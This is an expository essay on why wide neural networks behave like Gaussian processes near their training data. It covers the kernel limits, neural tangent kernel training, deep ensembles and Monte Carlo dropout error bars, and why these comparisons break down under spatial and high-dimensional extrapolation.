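# Why deep networks resemble Gaussian processes near their training data, and where the comparison fails under spatial extrapolation

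## Gaussian processes, and what near and far from the data mean

A deep neural network is a computer model that learns a function from examples, such as labelled photographs or soil samples paired with the climate at each site, and then predicts outputs for new inputs. Many people trust these predictions because similar inputs get similar outputs, so a network that is right at its training points should be nearly right between them. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model as interpolating when an input resembles the training set, and adds that neural networks generally do this very well. A Gaussian process, an older statistical model, has the same behaviour built into its definition. It also supplies an error bar that usually widens as the input moves away from the data, which an ordinary network lacks. Theorists have proved that certain networks become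 Gaussian processes as they grow very wide, and these proofs give the intuition some of its credibility. The intuition is hardest to rely on when a network predicts for places where nobody has taken measurements.

A network builds its function from simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Another is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. The units between input and output form hidden layers, and the width of a layer is the number of units in it. A deep network stacks several hidden layers. With a single hidden layer of H tanh units, the whole network is the formula that Rasmussen (2023), in *Gaussian Processes*, gives for it:

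f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ tanh(Σⱼ uᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to H.

The numbers u, v and b are the network's adjustable parameters. Training changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the examples. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, which tends to favour smoother functions.

### The Gaussian process and its two formulas

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define it by a property of finite samples: for any finite set of inputs, the values of the function at those inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, which modellers usually set to zero, and a kernel then fix everything else. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, and so it determines which inputs count as similar. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

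k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s² is the variance of the function at any one input and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly the distance one has to move before the function can change appreciably.

Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior. Learning means conditioning it on the observations. One could in principle draw a great many functions from the prior and throw away those that miss the data, but for Gaussians the algebra gives the answer directly. Take n training inputs with observed outputs y, each carrying independent noise of variance σ². Let K be the n × n table of covariances between the training inputs, I the identity matrix, and c the list of covariances between a new input x and each training input. As the chapter *Regression* of the same textbook derives, the distribution of f(x) given the data, the posterior, is Gaussian with

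mean m(x) = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance v(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c.

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The variance is its prior value, k(x, x), minus a term that represents what the observations reveal about f(x). The variance formula does not include the outputs y, so once the kernel and the noise level are set, the error bar depends only on where the training inputs lie, and surprising measurements do not widen it.

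### One training point

For example, suppose we have one noise-free observation, y = 1 at x = 0, and a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and s² = 1. Then K = 1, c = exp(−x²/2), and the posterior at x has mean exp(−x²/2) and variance 1 − exp(−x²).

| Distance from the training point | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

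People expect two properties in this table to carry over to networks. Predictions agree with the data close to it, and uncertainty rises farther away. Researchers have tried to justify this expectation with wide-network theory and with a Bayesian reading of dropout, the practice of switching units off at random during training.

In the last row, at x = 3, the mean returns to about zero because the modeller set the prior mean to zero, and the observation has almost no effect there. With a prior mean of 10, the prediction would be about 9.9. Far from the data, this Gaussian process's predictions mostly reflect its prior assumptions, and the useful part of each prediction is its wide error bar.

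The length-scale ℓ determines what counts as far from the data. With ℓ = 3 instead of 1, the point at x = 3 has a mean of 0.61 and a variance of 0.63, the same as x = 1 had before. Modellers usually set ℓ by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outputs under the model. *Regression* demonstrates this on artificial data generated with ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Fixing ℓ at 0.3 reduces the estimated noise to 0.00005, and the error bars widen sharply just beyond each data point. With ℓ fixed at 3, the estimated noise rises to 0.89 because the model treats most of the real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher at the true values. But it only measures how well a length-scale fits where there are data. If a soil property varies slowly across a plain but quickly in the mountains next to it, a length-scale fitted on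 the plain will make the error bars in the mountains too narrow.

Whether uncertainty rises away from the data also depends on the kernel. The kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ describes straight lines through the origin with a random slope. One noise-free observation, y = 1 at x = 1, fixes the slope, so the posterior mean is x and the variance is zero everywhere, including at x = 1,000. This is a valid Gaussian process, but its zero variance is correct only if the true function is a straight line through the origin. The variance would still be zero if the function had another shape, so it can't reveal the error. Even with a proof that a network behaves like a Gaussian process, we need to know the kernel to tell whether its error bars grow away from the data.

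### Near in which space

A kernel needs a distance, or at least some measure of similarity, and there are several to choose from. The most literal is distance between raw inputs, such as pixel values, or rainfall in millimetres and temperature in degrees. This distance depends on the units, so modellers have to correct for them. Rasmussen and Williams, predicting the torques of a robot arm from 21 inputs, rescaled every input to unit variance and then fitted a separate length-scale to each, so that a step in a joint's position could count for more or less than the same step in its acceleration. Their Gaussian process had an error of 1.1 per cent of the variance in the test outputs, against 7.5 per cent for a linear model. For images, raw distance is a poor guide to meaning. Shifting a photograph of a striped cat sideways by a few pixels changes a large share of the pixel values, but the photograph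 still shows the same cat.

Distance in feature space is the distance between inputs after a transformation, whose output may be a hand-picked set of predictors or the activations of a network's last hidden layer. When the features come from a trained network, these distances depend on its training. Two very different inputs can be close together if the network didn't need to separate them to fit the training labels.

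Geostatisticians have long used Gaussian process regression under the name of kriging, whose theory the French mathematician Georges Matheron developed in 1960. In kriging, the kernel takes coordinates, so distance is measured on the ground and a prediction depends mostly on the nearest measurements. A network that maps soil or vegetation often takes climate, elevation and satellite readings as inputs instead, so for that network two places are close when their readings are close. Central Chile and coastal California are about 9,000 kilometres apart, but their similar Mediterranean climates make them close in features. Two valleys on either side of a ridge may be only ten kilometres apart but far apart in features because they get very different rainfall. Neither distance is enough to determine whether a prediction will be good. The same climate can produce different soils over different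 rock, and a network without rock type among its inputs can't distinguish such places.

### Outside what

The meaning of "extrapolation" changes with the measure of distance. According to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), Kolmogorov and Wiener worked in the 1940s with Gaussian processes in time, and defined extrapolation as predicting a process's future from its past and interpolation as filling in values between observations. These definitions are clear enough on a time line, but people have generalised them to many inputs in ways that no longer agree.

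The geometric version uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, its boundary is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting at a new input outside the hull is extrapolation.

Near and far can also be defined statistically, by comparing distributions. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a mathematical study of extrapolation in high dimensions, uses separate probability measures for the training and test data and examines which assumptions about the target function make stable prediction possible when the two differ. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike those the training distribution produces. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) makes the distinction by density, since flexible models do well where training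 data are dense and their performance often degrades quickly elsewhere. Much of the theory covers only test inputs that resemble the training data. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) derive the link between wide networks and Gaussian processes under the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, and they state that this excludes shifts between the two.

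Spatial extrapolation means predicting for areas with no training data, whatever the predictor values there. A soil map of a country with no soil samples is a spatial extrapolation even if the country's climate is ordinary and lies inside the hull of the sampled countries' climates.

These senses can disagree even in very simple cases. If the training points lie on a circle of radius 3, the centre is inside their convex hull, since it is the average of any two opposite points. But it is also at distance 3 from every training point, in a region where the training distribution has no mass. A Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 1 keeps a variance of about 0.999 at the centre, however many training points are on the circle.

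### Why the convex hull fails in high dimension

A worse problem with the hull sense is that almost every new point falls outside the hull when the inputs have many dimensions. This happens because most of the volume in high dimensions lies near the edge. The outer 5 per cent of a disc's radius holds about 10 per cent of its area, but the same shell of a 100-dimensional ball holds 99.4 per cent of its volume. A random sample therefore lies almost entirely near the rim, and the flat faces of its hull cut across the inside of the ball. The next random point also lies near the rim, so it almost always falls beyond those faces. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that, under this definition, even ordinary prediction on data from the training distribution requires extrapolation.

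Preventing this would take an impractically large sample. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992) proved in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that the convex hull of points drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional cube fills almost none of the cube until there are roughly 2.136ⁿ points, and almost all of it soon after. For n = 100, that is about 10³³ points.

Balestriero and colleagues showed the same effect on real images. They passed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a million training images and 100,000 test images, through ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network that represents each image with 512 coordinates. With 10 of those coordinates, picked at random, 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 coordinates it was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent. Lying on a thin curve doesn't by itself make test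 points more likely to fall inside the hull, because a curve can wind through all the dimensions, and the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat subspace containing it. (Their theorem for points in a ball misstates what happens at a threshold near 2^(d/2) samples in d dimensions. That is when some sample points first fall inside the hull of the others, and many more samples are needed before the hull contains a typical new point.) They conclude that networks extrapolate nearly all the time in the geometric sense and still work well, so hull membership is a bad predictor of performance.

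In a reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) trained small networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, then compressed the 128 activations of the last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve the original accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the training hull. I would not put much weight on the finding about the hull.

 

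Balestriero and colleagues had already run eight standard dimension-reduction methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the convex hull of the others, but the two-dimensional pictures placed many corners inside the hull of the rest. If classification stays accurate after compression, the compression kept the information about classes, but it may not have kept the geometry.

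When images were compressed to 16 dimensions, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance was the better predictor of whether the network classified an image correctly. Networks made more errors on images inside the hull but far from any training point, and tended to be right on images just outside the hull but close to a training point. This difference was larger in the better networks, and the pattern was less clear for the weakest networks on the colour photographs. Similarly, for models of atoms, *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) reports that predictions almost always fall outside the training hull, and proposes using the density of training points in the representation space to judge where a model is reliable.

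Distance to the data, measured in a suitable space, also determines the error bar in the one-point example. But Bonnasse-Gahot's test images came from the same collections as the training images, so even the most distant were only moderately far from them.

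## Proofs that very wide networks are Gaussian processes

In the mid-1990s Radford Neal, at the University of Toronto, showed that an untrained network with random weights and a very large number of hidden units is approximately a Gaussian process, and so has a kernel. Later work extended this result to deep networks and then to trained ones. For trained networks, the average prediction matches that of a Gaussian process, but the error bar does not.

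### One hidden layer and the central limit theorem

We can write the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section as f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ hᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i and i runs from 1 to H. We draw all the weights at random, as programmers do before training. The output weights vᵢ have mean zero and variance ω²/H, and the weights inside each unit come from one common distribution, independently of the other units.

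At a fixed input x, f(x) is then a sum of H independent terms vᵢhᵢ(x). Each has mean zero and variance ω²E[h(x)²]/H, where E denotes the average over random draws of a unit's weights. The variance of the sum is therefore ω²E[h(x)²] at every width; without the factor 1/H, it would grow in proportion to the width. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of f(x) approaches a Gaussian as H grows.

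A Gaussian process also requires the outputs at any finite set of inputs to be jointly Gaussian. The vector of outputs at m inputs, (f(x₁), …, f(xₘ)), is again a sum of H independent vectors, one for each hidden unit. By the multivariate central limit theorem, the outputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, so the limiting network is a Gaussian process.

The kernel comes from the same sum. Multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average. Products of two different output weights average to zero, and H equal terms remain:

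k(x, x′) = ω² E[h(x) h(x′)].

Two outputs are correlated to the extent that a random hidden unit responds to both inputs in the same way.

Neal proved that this limit exists but did not give a usable formula for the kernel. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived formulas for two types of unit, which differ in which inputs count as similar. For S-shaped units and long input vectors, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs is close to 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs, so it is 0.89 at 10 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. The other type of unit responds only near its own centre, with a Gaussian-shaped bump of width σ. If the centres spread much more widely than the data, the kernel is nearly the squared-exponential one from the one-point example, with length-scale √2σ.

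The result needs the same conditions as the central limit theorem. The output weights must have finite variance, and Neal found that heavy-tailed weights can lead to non-Gaussian processes. The units must also be independent. Bayesian modellers often treat the variance of the weights as unknown and average over its possible values, but Williams noted that the limit is then no longer a Gaussian process, because all the units share the unknown variance. At finite width the match is only approximate. Williams expected the gap to shrink like 1/√H, where H is the number of hidden units. In simulations with a single input, a network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to perform like the Gaussian process, though sometimes 10 were enough.

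### Adding layers

In a deep network, each hidden layer after the first receives the outputs of another random layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, handled this by letting the layers become infinitely wide one at a time. Once the first layer is infinitely wide, the sums entering the second layer's units are independent draws from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

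This gives a recursion for the kernel. Let d be the number of inputs, φ the nonlinear function, and σ_w² and σ_b² the numbers that set the variances of the weights and biases. The weighted sums entering the first hidden layer have covariance

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d,

where x · x′ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Each hidden layer then turns the kernel it receives into a new one:

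k_new(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z) φ(z′)].

Here z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their variances and covariance come from the previous layer's kernel. Each step therefore needs only these three numbers for a pair of inputs, not the individual weights. Putting the final kernel into the posterior formulas of the previous section gives the exact Bayesian predictions of an infinitely wide deep network without training it.

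The argument that widens the layers one at a time has a gap, because all the layers of a real network are finite. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that at any finite width the sums entering the second layer are only approximately Gaussian, so the speed at which one layer converges might affect the limit of the next. They proved that the network still converges to the Gaussian process with the recursive kernel if all the hidden layers widen together, even at different rates. Their main condition is that the nonlinear function stays within a linear bound, |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u|, because faster growth could produce extreme values too often for the central limit theorem to hold. ReLU and the usual S-shaped functions satisfy this condition, but the exponential function does not.

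Matthews and colleagues also compared 2,000 random ReLU networks with 2,000 draws from the matching process. The difference between them shrank as the networks widened, though more slowly for deeper networks. Even at modest width, Bayesian neural networks with three hidden layers of 50 units nearly matched the process on five of six small datasets. Greg Yang, in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), extended the limit to architectures that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks, provided that the output weights are independent of the hidden ones.

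### The ReLU kernel in numbers

For ReLU units the average in the recursion has an exact formula, the arc-cosine kernel. With zero biases and one hidden layer, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs separated by an angle θ is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

The angle θ between two inputs matters because a ReLU unit without a bias is on for half of all input directions. Of the units that are on for one input, a share (π − θ)/π is also on for the other, which is 94 per cent at 10 degrees and half at 90 degrees. For each further layer, one takes the angle whose cosine is the previous layer's correlation and applies the formula again.

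| Angle between inputs | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| 45° | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 |

The architecture and random weights alone therefore make a network's outputs at nearby inputs correlated. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and we observe y = 1, without noise, at one input. Exact Bayesian inference with the one-layer kernel then gives a mean of 0.985 and a variance of 0.029 at an input of the same length 10 degrees away. At 90 degrees, the mean is 0.318 and the variance is 0.90. This correlation is the mathematical basis for the intuition that networks give similar answers for similar inputs.

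The table also shows a drawback of depth, which raises the correlation between inputs that are far apart in angle. As depth grows without limit, every correlation tends to 1, and in that limit the kernel is the same for every pair of directions. The correlation depends only on the angle, so two inputs in the same direction have correlation 1 whatever the distance between them, which matters far from the data.

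### What training does to a wide network

Exact Bayesian inference is rare in practice. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, the small error-reducing steps described earlier. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a second kernel governs this process.

Suppose that the training loss is half the sum of squared errors. To reduce the error at a training input xᵢ, gradient descent moves every weight in proportion to its effect on f(xᵢ). The same movement changes the output at any other input x, and the size of the change is proportional to

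Θ(x, xᵢ) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ),

where the sum runs over all the weights and biases θₚ. This is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights matter for both inputs. If the training steps are very small, the output at x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is exact at any width, but it is hard to solve because Θ depends on the weights, which change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, the kernel Θ starts out the same for every random draw of the weights and stays constant during training. Each weight moves by a vanishingly small amount, but there are so many weights that the output still changes by a finite amount. In a small experiment, the kernel of networks with 500 units per layer grew visibly over 200 training steps, while with 10,000 units it stayed almost fixed.

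For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the tangent kernel is the sum of the arc-cosine correlation, which comes from the output weights, and cos θ (π − θ)/π, which comes from the hidden weights. Divided by its value at zero angle, the tangent kernel is 0.958 at 10 degrees and 0.159 at 90 degrees, so it falls off faster than the starting kernel.

With Θ constant, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. The errors at the training inputs decay to zero, and the fully trained network is

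f(x) = f₀(x) + a(x)ᵀ (y − f₀), with a(x) = T⁻¹ g(x).

Here f₀(x) is the network's output at x before training, and f₀ alone is the vector of its outputs at the training inputs. T is the matrix of Θ values between training inputs, and g(x) is the vector of Θ values between x and each training input. The trained function is the initial random function plus a weighted sum of its errors at the training inputs.

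When we average the trained networks' predictions over many random starts, the initial outputs average to zero, which leaves g(x)ᵀ T⁻¹ y. This is the posterior mean from the previous section, with Θ as the kernel and no noise. So the average prediction of many fully trained wide networks is exactly the prediction of a Gaussian process.

Before training is complete, the average differs from that prediction because some patterns in the data take much longer to fit than others. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading patterns for 512 handwritten digits. The first, which is almost constant across the digits, is fitted about 42 times as fast as the second. Stopping early therefore leaves the slowest patterns mostly unfitted, and these are often the noisy ones.

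Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved a version in which all the layers widen together. They showed that, throughout training, a network differs by an amount of order 1/√H from its linear approximation in the weights around their random starting values. The theorem requires a small enough learning rate and covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it gives no guarantee for arbitrarily large inputs.

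To test the formulas, they trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units, on 128 examples and computed the outputs along the line between two training inputs. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the theory closely throughout training. In other experiments, the gap between a network and its linearised version grew with the size of the dataset, so a width that is ample for 128 examples may be too small for 50,000.

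### Why the spread is not the posterior variance

It is tempting to go one step further and read the spread of many trained networks as the Gaussian process's error bar. Practitioners train such collections, called deep ensembles, to measure uncertainty. But the trained-network formula implies a different variance. With K and c as in the previous section, both computed from the starting kernel k, the variance of f(x) over random starts is

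k(x, x) − 2 a(x)ᵀ c + a(x)ᵀ K a(x).

If the weights a(x) were K⁻¹c, this would reduce to the posterior variance k(x, x) − cᵀK⁻¹c. Gradient descent instead uses weights computed from Θ. Lee and colleagues concluded that the trained networks are not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model, except when the two kernels are proportional, as they are for networks with no nonlinearity and no biases.

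We can calculate the size of the discrepancy for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. Suppose again that we have one noise-free observation, y = 1, and that all inputs have the same length, with k(x, x) = 1 and therefore Θ(x, x) = 2.

| At an angle from the training input of | 10° | 90° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average prediction of the trained networks | 0.958 | 0.159 |
| Variance across the trained networks | 0.030 | 0.924 |
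| Posterior variance with the tangent kernel Θ | 0.165 | 1.949 |
| Posterior variance with the starting kernel k | 0.029 | 0.899 |

The trained networks have the mean of one Gaussian process and a variance close to that of another. At 10 degrees, the process with the same mean has a variance more than five times as large as the networks' spread, so anyone who uses the ensemble's spread as that process's error bar will be overconfident. A single trained network is only one draw, so it gives no estimate of the spread.

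He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain the missing variance. The tangent kernel Θ is the sum of k, which comes from the output weights, and a part from all the earlier layers. The random starting function has covariance k, but training uses the full kernel Θ. They add to each network a random function with covariance Θ − k and keep that function fixed during training. In the infinite-width limit, every corrected network is an exact draw from the posterior with kernel Θ, and He and colleagues proved that the corrected ensemble makes more conservative predictions than the ordinary one. Alternatively, training only the output weights makes Θ equal to k, so ordinary ensemble members are exact posterior draws, but the hidden layers stay random.

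Khan, Immer and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, found a different correspondence that does not need infinite width. They start from a trained network and approximate the Bayesian posterior over its weights by a Gaussian centred on the trained values. After they simplify the second derivatives of the loss, this Gaussian is exactly the posterior of a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output. A linear model with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process, and here its kernel is the neural tangent kernel at the trained weights, up to a constant factor. The resulting error bars come from a proper posterior, but it is the posterior of a linear approximation around one solution, fitted to adjusted outputs instead of the original measurements, so the error bars are only as good as that approximation.

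### How fast trained networks approach the limit

A limit theorem doesn't establish how wide a network has to be. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bounded the Wasserstein distance between a trained network with one hidden layer and its limiting Gaussian process. This distance is the root-mean-square difference between draws from the two distributions when the draws are paired to make that difference as small as possible. At any given test input, the squared distance is at most of order log H / H, where H is the number of hidden units. Increasing H from 700 to 1,000 lowers log H / H from 0.0094 to 0.0069, which lowers the bound on the distance itself by about 14 per cent.

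For illustration, they trained 100 networks with S-shaped units at width 700 and another 100 at width 1,000, each on two training points. They plotted the resulting functions from −10 to 10 with the mean and 95 per cent band of the limiting process. The limiting process approximated the networks at both widths. The band comes from the variance formula for trained networks, so it is not a posterior error bar. In a second experiment, with one training point, they trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the measured distance fell with width roughly as a power law.

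The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and smooth, bounded nonlinear functions. This excludes ReLU, although Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold there too. The constants in the bound depend on the test input, so a width that is enough at one input may not be enough at another. The bound also has the cube of the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table T in a denominator. Two nearly identical training inputs make that eigenvalue tiny and the bound very loose, and large datasets often contain near-duplicates. Another term grows with the eighth power of training time, but it still vanishes as width goes to infinity if training time grows only polynomially with width.

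### An exact formula for finite networks

At finite width the kernel changes during training, but the equation for df(x)/dt is still exact, and integrating it gives a formula for the prediction. Pedro Domingos published this result in 2020, and Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, prove it and extend it. Let the loss be the average of ℓ over N examples. By the chain rule, the rate of change of f(x) is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's effect on f(x) times that weight's rate of change. Gradient descent sets the second factor, which is itself a sum over the training examples. Regrouping the terms by example and adding up the changes from time 0 to time T gives

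f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ Θₜ(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ(t) dt.

Here Θₜ is the tangent kernel at time t, and ℓ′ₙ(t) is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output at xₙ. For squared error, this derivative is 2(fₜ(xₙ) − yₙ), twice the current error. So an example contributes most to the prediction at x if the network's error on it was large while the gradients at x and xₙ were similar. Once the network fits the example, the example's contribution stops growing.

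The formula writes every prediction as the initial output plus a weighted combination over training examples, but this does not show that networks interpolate. The derivation uses only the chain rule and very small steps, so the formula holds for any differentiable model, including ones that extrapolate without limit. One example is the straight line through the origin from the previous section. If gradient descent fits its slope to the same single point, the tangent kernel is the earlier xx′, and the formula holds exactly at any distance from that point. The weights need not be positive or sum to one, so the prediction can lie far outside the range of the training outputs.

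Similarity in the formula also differs from closeness between inputs. Guo and colleagues emphasise that two inputs can be far apart in ordinary distance but have similar gradients, or the reverse. The formula does not turn a finite network into a Gaussian process, because it contains no prior or predictive variance, and its kernel depends on the training labels, which affect the weights.

Domingos assumed very small training steps, each using the whole dataset, but in practice networks train in larger steps on small random batches. Guo and colleagues proved versions of the result for four standard small-batch methods, including Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. They describe the expected output, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Momentum adds a memory of past gradients that fades exponentially, and Adam's rescaling changes which gradient directions count most in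 the similarity. The proofs need smooth models, so they too exclude ReLU.

### What the infinite-width limit leaves out

The limit theorems fix the number of training examples and let the width grow, so the hidden layers hardly change. Helias and colleagues point out that under Bayesian inference the infinitely wide network's internal representations do not depend on the training target, and that the tangent kernel captures only small movements of the weights. In the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, for example, two inputs at right angles have correlation 0.318 whether the task gives them the same label or opposite ones. A finite network can change its hidden units during training so that inputs with the same label move closer together and inputs with different labels move apart, which is called feature learning. Helias and colleagues consider it central to explaining why real networks perform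 better than the fixed-kernel theory and need fewer examples.

How far a given network is from the limit has to be measured. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network, an image-recognition model with 1,024 channels per layer, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, and it stayed close to its linearised version. They also warned that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linear regime. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that practical networks move well away from their starting point, since the best of them substantially outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts.

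Two newer theories let the width and the number of examples grow in proportion. In one, feature learning only rescales the infinite-width kernel, and in the other the kernel changes more flexibly to fit the data. In both, the kernel depends on the training labels, so the error bar depends on those labels as well as on where the training inputs lie. We can then no longer work out from a network's architecture alone which inputs it will treat as near its training data.

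## The argument that dropout approximates Bayesian inference

Wide-network theory gives an error bar only for networks close to the infinite-width limit, and measuring it with an ensemble requires training many networks. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which gets an error bar from one trained network of ordinary width and so takes much less computation. It relies on dropout, which many programmers already used in training.

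Each time a training example passes through the network, dropout keeps each unit on with probability p and otherwise sets its output to zero. Programmers adopted it because it reduces overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit the noise in its training examples. At prediction time they normally leave every unit on and multiply the weights by p, which keeps the average signal the same as in training. The network then gives one answer with no error bar. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps switching units off at random during prediction. It runs the same input through the network many times, uses the average as the prediction, and treats the spread as uncertainty.

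Anybody can compute that spread. Gal and Ghahramani's contribution was an argument that it approximates the posterior uncertainty of a Gaussian process model.

### From a Gaussian process to the dropout loss

The argument starts from the kernel in Neal's limit, an average over random hidden units. Gal and Ghahramani replace the average with a sum over H randomly drawn units:

k̂(x, x′) = (1/H) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) φ(wᵢ · x′ + bᵢ).

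This kernel has finite rank, so once the units are drawn, every function from the process is a weighted sum of the same H unit outputs. A Gaussian process with this kernel is therefore a one-hidden-layer network with Gaussian output weights. Feeding the output of one process into another gives a deep Gaussian process, whose finite-rank version is a deep network with random weights. The prior gives each weight a variance of 1/l², where l is a length-scale, so a large l means small weights and smooth functions.

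The Gaussian process enters the argument through the prior. With a finite number of units, the model is a Bayesian neural network, and only the limit theorems connect it to the full Gaussian process.

Bayesian prediction requires the posterior distribution of the weights, for which no usable formula exists. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Gal and Ghahramani choose a family q in which the weight matrix of layer i is

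Wᵢ = Mᵢ diag(zᵢ).

Mᵢ is a fixed matrix, and zᵢ is a list of independent random values, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Each 0 in zᵢ sets one column of the matrix to zero, which removes one unit of the layer below. Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as applying dropout, and the matrices Mᵢ are the weights that dropout training learns.

"Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ r), which is the average under q of log(q/r). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Minimising the divergence from q to the posterior is equivalent to minimising

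−E_q[log-likelihood of the data] + KL(q ‖ prior),

because the two differ only by a constant that does not depend on q. The first term rewards a good fit and the second keeps q near the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani estimate the first term with one random draw of the switches for each example, exactly as a training step with dropout does. They approximate the second by p l²/2 times the sum of the squared weights, plus a similar term for the biases. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with variance 1/τ, dividing everything by τN, where N is the number of examples, gives

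(1/N) Σₙ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + (p l² / 2Nτ) × (sum of squared weights).

Ordinary dropout training minimises the same expression, with the weight-decay constant λ in place of p l²/2Nτ. Setting the two equal gives the noise precision:

τ = p l² / (2Nλ).

On this reading, programmers who trained networks with dropout and weight decay were already doing approximate Bayesian inference. Gal and Ghahramani state that the derivation holds for networks of any depth with any nonlinear function, and they extend it to classification.

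### The error bar in numbers

Let ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T be the outputs of T random passes for the same input x. The predictive mean and variance are

mean ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − (mean)².

The first part of the variance represents measurement noise. The rest is the spread of the predictions across passes, which is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would reduce.

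If p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 200 and λ = 0.0001, then τ = 0.9/0.04 = 22.5, so the noise variance is 0.044 and its standard deviation is 0.21. If four passes return 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5, their mean is 2.1 and their variance is 0.065. The total variance is 0.109, a standard deviation of 0.33. Four passes are too few in practice. This value of τ assumes a factor of ½ on the squared error in the loss. Without that factor, the same λ gives τ = 45, because doubling the error term has the same effect as halving the weight decay.

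The noise term is the same at every input, so only the spread of the passes can show whether a region is well sampled or empty.

### Why the variance cannot peak in a gap

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units we can work out the spread exactly. Let φᵢ(x) be the output of hidden unit i before dropout, wᵢ its output weight and zᵢ its switch. The output is Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ φᵢ(x) plus a constant. If dropout acts on the hidden units and leaves the inputs alone, the switches are the only random quantities. They are independent, and each has variance p(1 − p), so

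Var f(x) = p(1 − p) Σᵢ wᵢ² φᵢ(x)².

Each φᵢ(x) is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upwards like half a parabola. This shape is convex, and a sum of convex functions with positive weights is also convex. Along any line segment, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends, so if the variance is small at two clusters of data, it must be small everywhere between them.

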